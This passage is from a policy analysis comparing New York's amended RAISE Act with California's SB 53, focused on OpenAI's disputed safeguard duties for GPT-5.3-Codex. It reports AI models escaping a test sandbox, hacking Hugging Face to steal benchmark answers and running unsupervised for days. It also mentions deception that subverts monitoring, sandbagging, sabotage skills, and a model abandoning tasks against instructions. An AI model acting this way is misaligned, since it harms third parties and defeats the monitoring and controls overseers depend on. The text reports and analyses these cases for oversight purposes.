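The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier text with wording taken largely from California's law and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March if counted from Hochul's signature on 19 December. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

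| | New York, June 2025 bill | New York, as amended | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's own framework | The company's own framework |
| Test information | Records detailed enough to replicate the tests | Public summary | Public summary |
| Misleading statements | Banned if made knowingly; omissions included | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned, with a good-faith exception |
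| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The June bill also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release. Gluck, working from a companion bill, lists injunctions among the amended Act's remedies, but the text of S. 8828 provides only for money penalties. The difference is large when a model's capabilities are uncertain, because a fine comes after any harm.

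### What New York still adds

The amended RAISE Act would treat the 42% model almost the same way as SB 53. Only the "cannot rule out" framework would create a duty, not the "demonstrated" one. A second violation could cost up to $3 million.

New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" could matter more. If a framework defined a threshold but didn't say what happens when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed it, the attorney general could argue that the description wasn't detailed enough. The company could fix this by adding a sentence saying that it treats such models as safe.

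New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter about uncertainty, because it requires companies to report some incidents before they are certain. The 72 hours start when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. New York has no matching rule for capabilities. A doubtful test score is not an incident, since most of the listed incidents involve actual death, injury or other harm.

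Both states count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Secret underperformance by a model on a biology test might qualify, but the company would first have to detect the deception.

New York's biggest addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. DWT contrasts this with California, where the agency overseeing the law has no such broad power.

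The office could probably use section 1429 to make companies disclose their uncertainty. A rule might require the invented company to report its 42% score and the 10-point error, or to explain in its framework what it does when results are inconclusive. A rule requiring stronger safeguards in such cases would be much easier to challenge. The Act imposes no general duty to apply safeguards, so the rule would not be implementing one, and the extra powers in section 1429 concern information. A company could also point out that the legislature had just repealed a duty of this kind.

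### Possible changes to the state laws

SB 53's main section, codified as the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, took effect in January 2026 with the wording Newsom had signed. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law. SB 53's own review process covers who the law applies to, but not what a company must do with a doubtful result. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

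Congress could replace both state laws. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts (overrides) it. DWT reports that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a fuller bill in July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would displace.

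Preemption would not necessarily mean less precaution. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the idea of a company framework but would have a federal official set its minimum requirements. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. This test is closer to the one New York abandoned than to either state's current law. Applying it would also require estimating the same probability the invented company can't work out.

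The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce act on incomplete evidence. If the Secretary preliminarily determined that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days before making a full finding. The word "imminent" would probably exclude most models whose danger is still in question.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The House proposal is still changing. On 19 November, Targeted News Service reported that Trahan had announced a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but the full text had not yet been released.

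## Do disclosure duties encourage or discourage companies from saying "cannot rule out"?

Disclosure duties give companies reasons both to admit doubt and to avoid admitting it. Saying "we cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is legally safer than claiming that a model is harmless. But the admission may trigger safeguards that the company promised in its framework, and since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California has been able to seek a penalty if the company fails to apply them. OpenAI faced such an allegation about five weeks after the law took effect.

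### The GPT-5.3-Codex designation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes a coding model that can work on long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but took "a precautionary approach because we cannot rule out the possibility" that it did.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI used three tests and set a threshold for each. In simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while the previous Codex model completed 8. The new model scored 90% on exploiting flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for the previous one, and the two scored the same on professional hacking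 puzzles. No earlier OpenAI model had passed all three thresholds.

OpenAI regarded passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of real targets. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI therefore had some grounds for concluding that the model fell short of High, but it designated the model High and added safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring users and checking the identity of those who often used the riskiest functions.

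### What OpenAI's framework required

The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement "for large-scale internal deployment".

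The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the designation had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

OpenAI had already set out its defence in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human".

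The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risks, next to the safeguards column. There OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass sandboxes and monitoring might undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so one could argue that the misalignment safeguards apply only where that risk exists.

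But the safeguards column contains no such condition. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would largely duplicate that entry.

The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI could make to show that it was protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI could perhaps have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but it would have had to make that case in a formal safeguards report, and its internal Safety Advisory Group would have had to be confident in it. OpenAI avoided that step by treating autonomy as a precondition. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring did not operate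 in real time and so could not prevent harm.

Several outside readers agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had also listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

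The critics' reading is better because it doesn't add a condition to the requirement. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, since SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework.

### Had OpenAI ruled out autonomy?

Even under its own reading, OpenAI needed grounds to believe the model lacked long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI had conceded in the system card that it did "not currently have robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy.

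OpenAI therefore treated two uncertain capabilities in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had the hacking capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy either, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

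The two capabilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. A model that could do this would come close to long-range autonomy, since the framework's example of autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. The two capabilities are not identical, because a model might automate a short attack but fail at a long one, or at one that required it to deceive people.

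The test results were mixed:

- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model continue to make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.
- OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- In Irregular's tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, against instructions, and the testers had to restart it.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found strong sabotage skills and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on inability. Its tasks were short, however, and it had told the model to commit sabotage.

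These results do not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but they fall well short of ruling it out.

One likely reason for the different treatment is that OpenAI had set thresholds in advance for its hacking tests but not for autonomy. When the model passed the hacking tests, OpenAI had to respond, but no autonomy score would have required it to do the same. If this is right, a company can avoid a "cannot rule out" determination by not developing a good test.

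### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had escaped from a test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now?"

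This was a stronger challenge than the one in February, because a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy would require the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI could still argue that a test run is not a "large-scale internal deployment". In any case, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run and other use of models with tools. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

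The July incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model. But it suggests that a company can find out very quickly, and through harm to someone else, that its models have a capability it had no robust way to test for.

Calvin and Johnston also thought that at least one of the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston accepted that the wording left room for dispute. Critical can require exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but in August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical.

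### Enforcement and OpenAI's call for a stronger law

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could not bring the case because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law).

California acted publicly only after the Hugging Face incident. It opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly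 developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims.

The state's summary of the lawsuit mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The suit may still clarify how much monitoring a developer owes the public, but it has not settled whether OpenAI had to follow its own framework as the Midas Project interprets it.

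OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but later asked for a stronger law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was proposing that Congress write SB 53 and similar laws into federal law and override the state versions. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development.

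*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules could protect OpenAI from competition by raising smaller companies' costs, but might also be necessary. As reported, these duties would apply during development whatever the company had concluded about a model's capabilities, so it would have less to gain from denying that a model might be dangerous.

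### Why a company might admit doubt

A hedged statement is hard to prove false. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate a cyberattack, one successful automated attack would have disproved it. "We cannot rule it out" would have remained true whatever later tests found, as long as OpenAI really was unsure. SB 53 also protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. California's lawsuit over deceptive safety claims gives companies another reason to avoid confidently reassuring the public.

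Under the EU code, a company can explain much of its doubt in a confidential Model Report. This makes it easier to be candid with the regulator, but the public learns less.

### Why a company might avoid admitting doubt

When a company applies a capability designation as a precaution, it can trigger promises that are now enforceable, while a finding of "not reached" on the same evidence triggers none. If OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High, the question of misalignment safeguards would not have arisen. That decision would have been awkward under OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI describes "not crossed" as an option when a model stays below the thresholds on its automated tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three.

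Outsiders can also check a designation more easily than a finding of "not reached". The Midas Project needed only the framework and the system card to make its allegation. To challenge a finding of "not reached", it would probably have needed detailed test records, which SB 53 does not require companies to publish. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for making a misleading statement as for failing to follow a framework, so a company that admits doubt risks as large a fine as one that does not, and outsiders are more likely to notice a violation.

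OpenAI might have argued that its promises applied only to models that reach High, and that it had merely treated this one as High. It did not make this argument in the system card or in its reported reply, and it had written that the designation was "activating the associated safeguards". Another company could avoid the problem by stating in its framework that a precautionary designation triggers only the safeguards the company names at the time. Designations would then be less risky for the company but less useful to everyone else.

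The best evidence that burdensome commitments discourage candour comes from Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its Responsible Scaling Policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially damaging slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of this pressure. The policy was voluntary, so his account doesn't show that SB 53 made the pressure worse.

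OpenAI's later conduct is evidence on the other side. It made its "cannot rule out" announcement about Astra six months after the Midas Project's allegation, and the accompanying measures were burdensome. OpenAI paused work on the model and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the computing it monitored. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and by then it had named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

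The claim that SB 53 discourages candour therefore rests mostly on reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex is a single case, and the company did admit doubt. If other companies chose "not reached" to avoid a duty, outsiders would have little way of knowing.

### Have companies made their frameworks vaguer?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53. Its second cybersecurity tier uses almost the same definition as High in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI lists no safeguards for it and instead promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level. The SB 53 framework omits the disputed misalignment requirement.

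OpenAI does address uncertainty in the new framework. It promises to include "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. The example describes past practice and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same every time. A regulator would find it harder to prove that a margin was inappropriate than that a specific safeguard was missing.

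OpenAI says it has two documents partly because they may define catastrophic risk differently. The older framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The new document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU code requires and the older framework leaves out. These differences justify a second document, but they don't explain why OpenAI left specific safeguards out of it.

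The disputed wording may become narrower. In February OpenAI promised to make the autonomy condition more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, saying this had always been the intended meaning. After the July incident, it announced a broader revision to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. A narrower trigger for one safeguard could therefore come with stronger protection overall. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

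According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it removed that policy's promise to pause development. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That reason has little to do with liability under SB 53.

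Gallagher, a critic of both companies, concludes that rules written by companies will "converge on the weakest rules". Gallagher thinks outside audits would not be enough, because an auditor could only confirm that a company had followed an undemanding framework. As an alternative, Gallagher points to financial accounting, where companies do not write the standards that auditors apply to them.

The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but would have an independent body write them. Ball's argument is strongest for standards on tests, which can go out of date within months. It is weaker for standards on what a company does when its tests are inconclusive, because that problem has persisted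 through several generations of models.

Two companies now have a less specific document for legal purposes and a more detailed voluntary one. This fits the theory that companies make vaguer promises when those promises are enforceable, but two examples can't establish the cause, especially since both companies also had competitive or administrative reasons for the changes.

### Does a routine designation tell the public less?

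If a company treats every new model as dangerous, readers can no longer use the designation to identify the models that are. This is nearly the case with OpenAI's biology designations. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other models in the GPT-5 series. The model scored below the median expert on repairing laboratory protocols and above the median expert on virology questions. From the "High" designation, the public can learn which safeguards apply but little about these differences in performance.

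It is also easy to lose the distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to "hit" High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI stated in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence of this. A reader who saw only Altman's description would have thought the capability was established.

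A designation is more informative when the company publishes the scores behind it and explains what would change its judgment. The GPT-5.3-Codex card included scores for hacking, so readers could see which attacks the model completed and which it failed. For autonomy, OpenAI named a proxy test but gave no score or threshold, so outsiders could not judge the finding its legal defence depended on.
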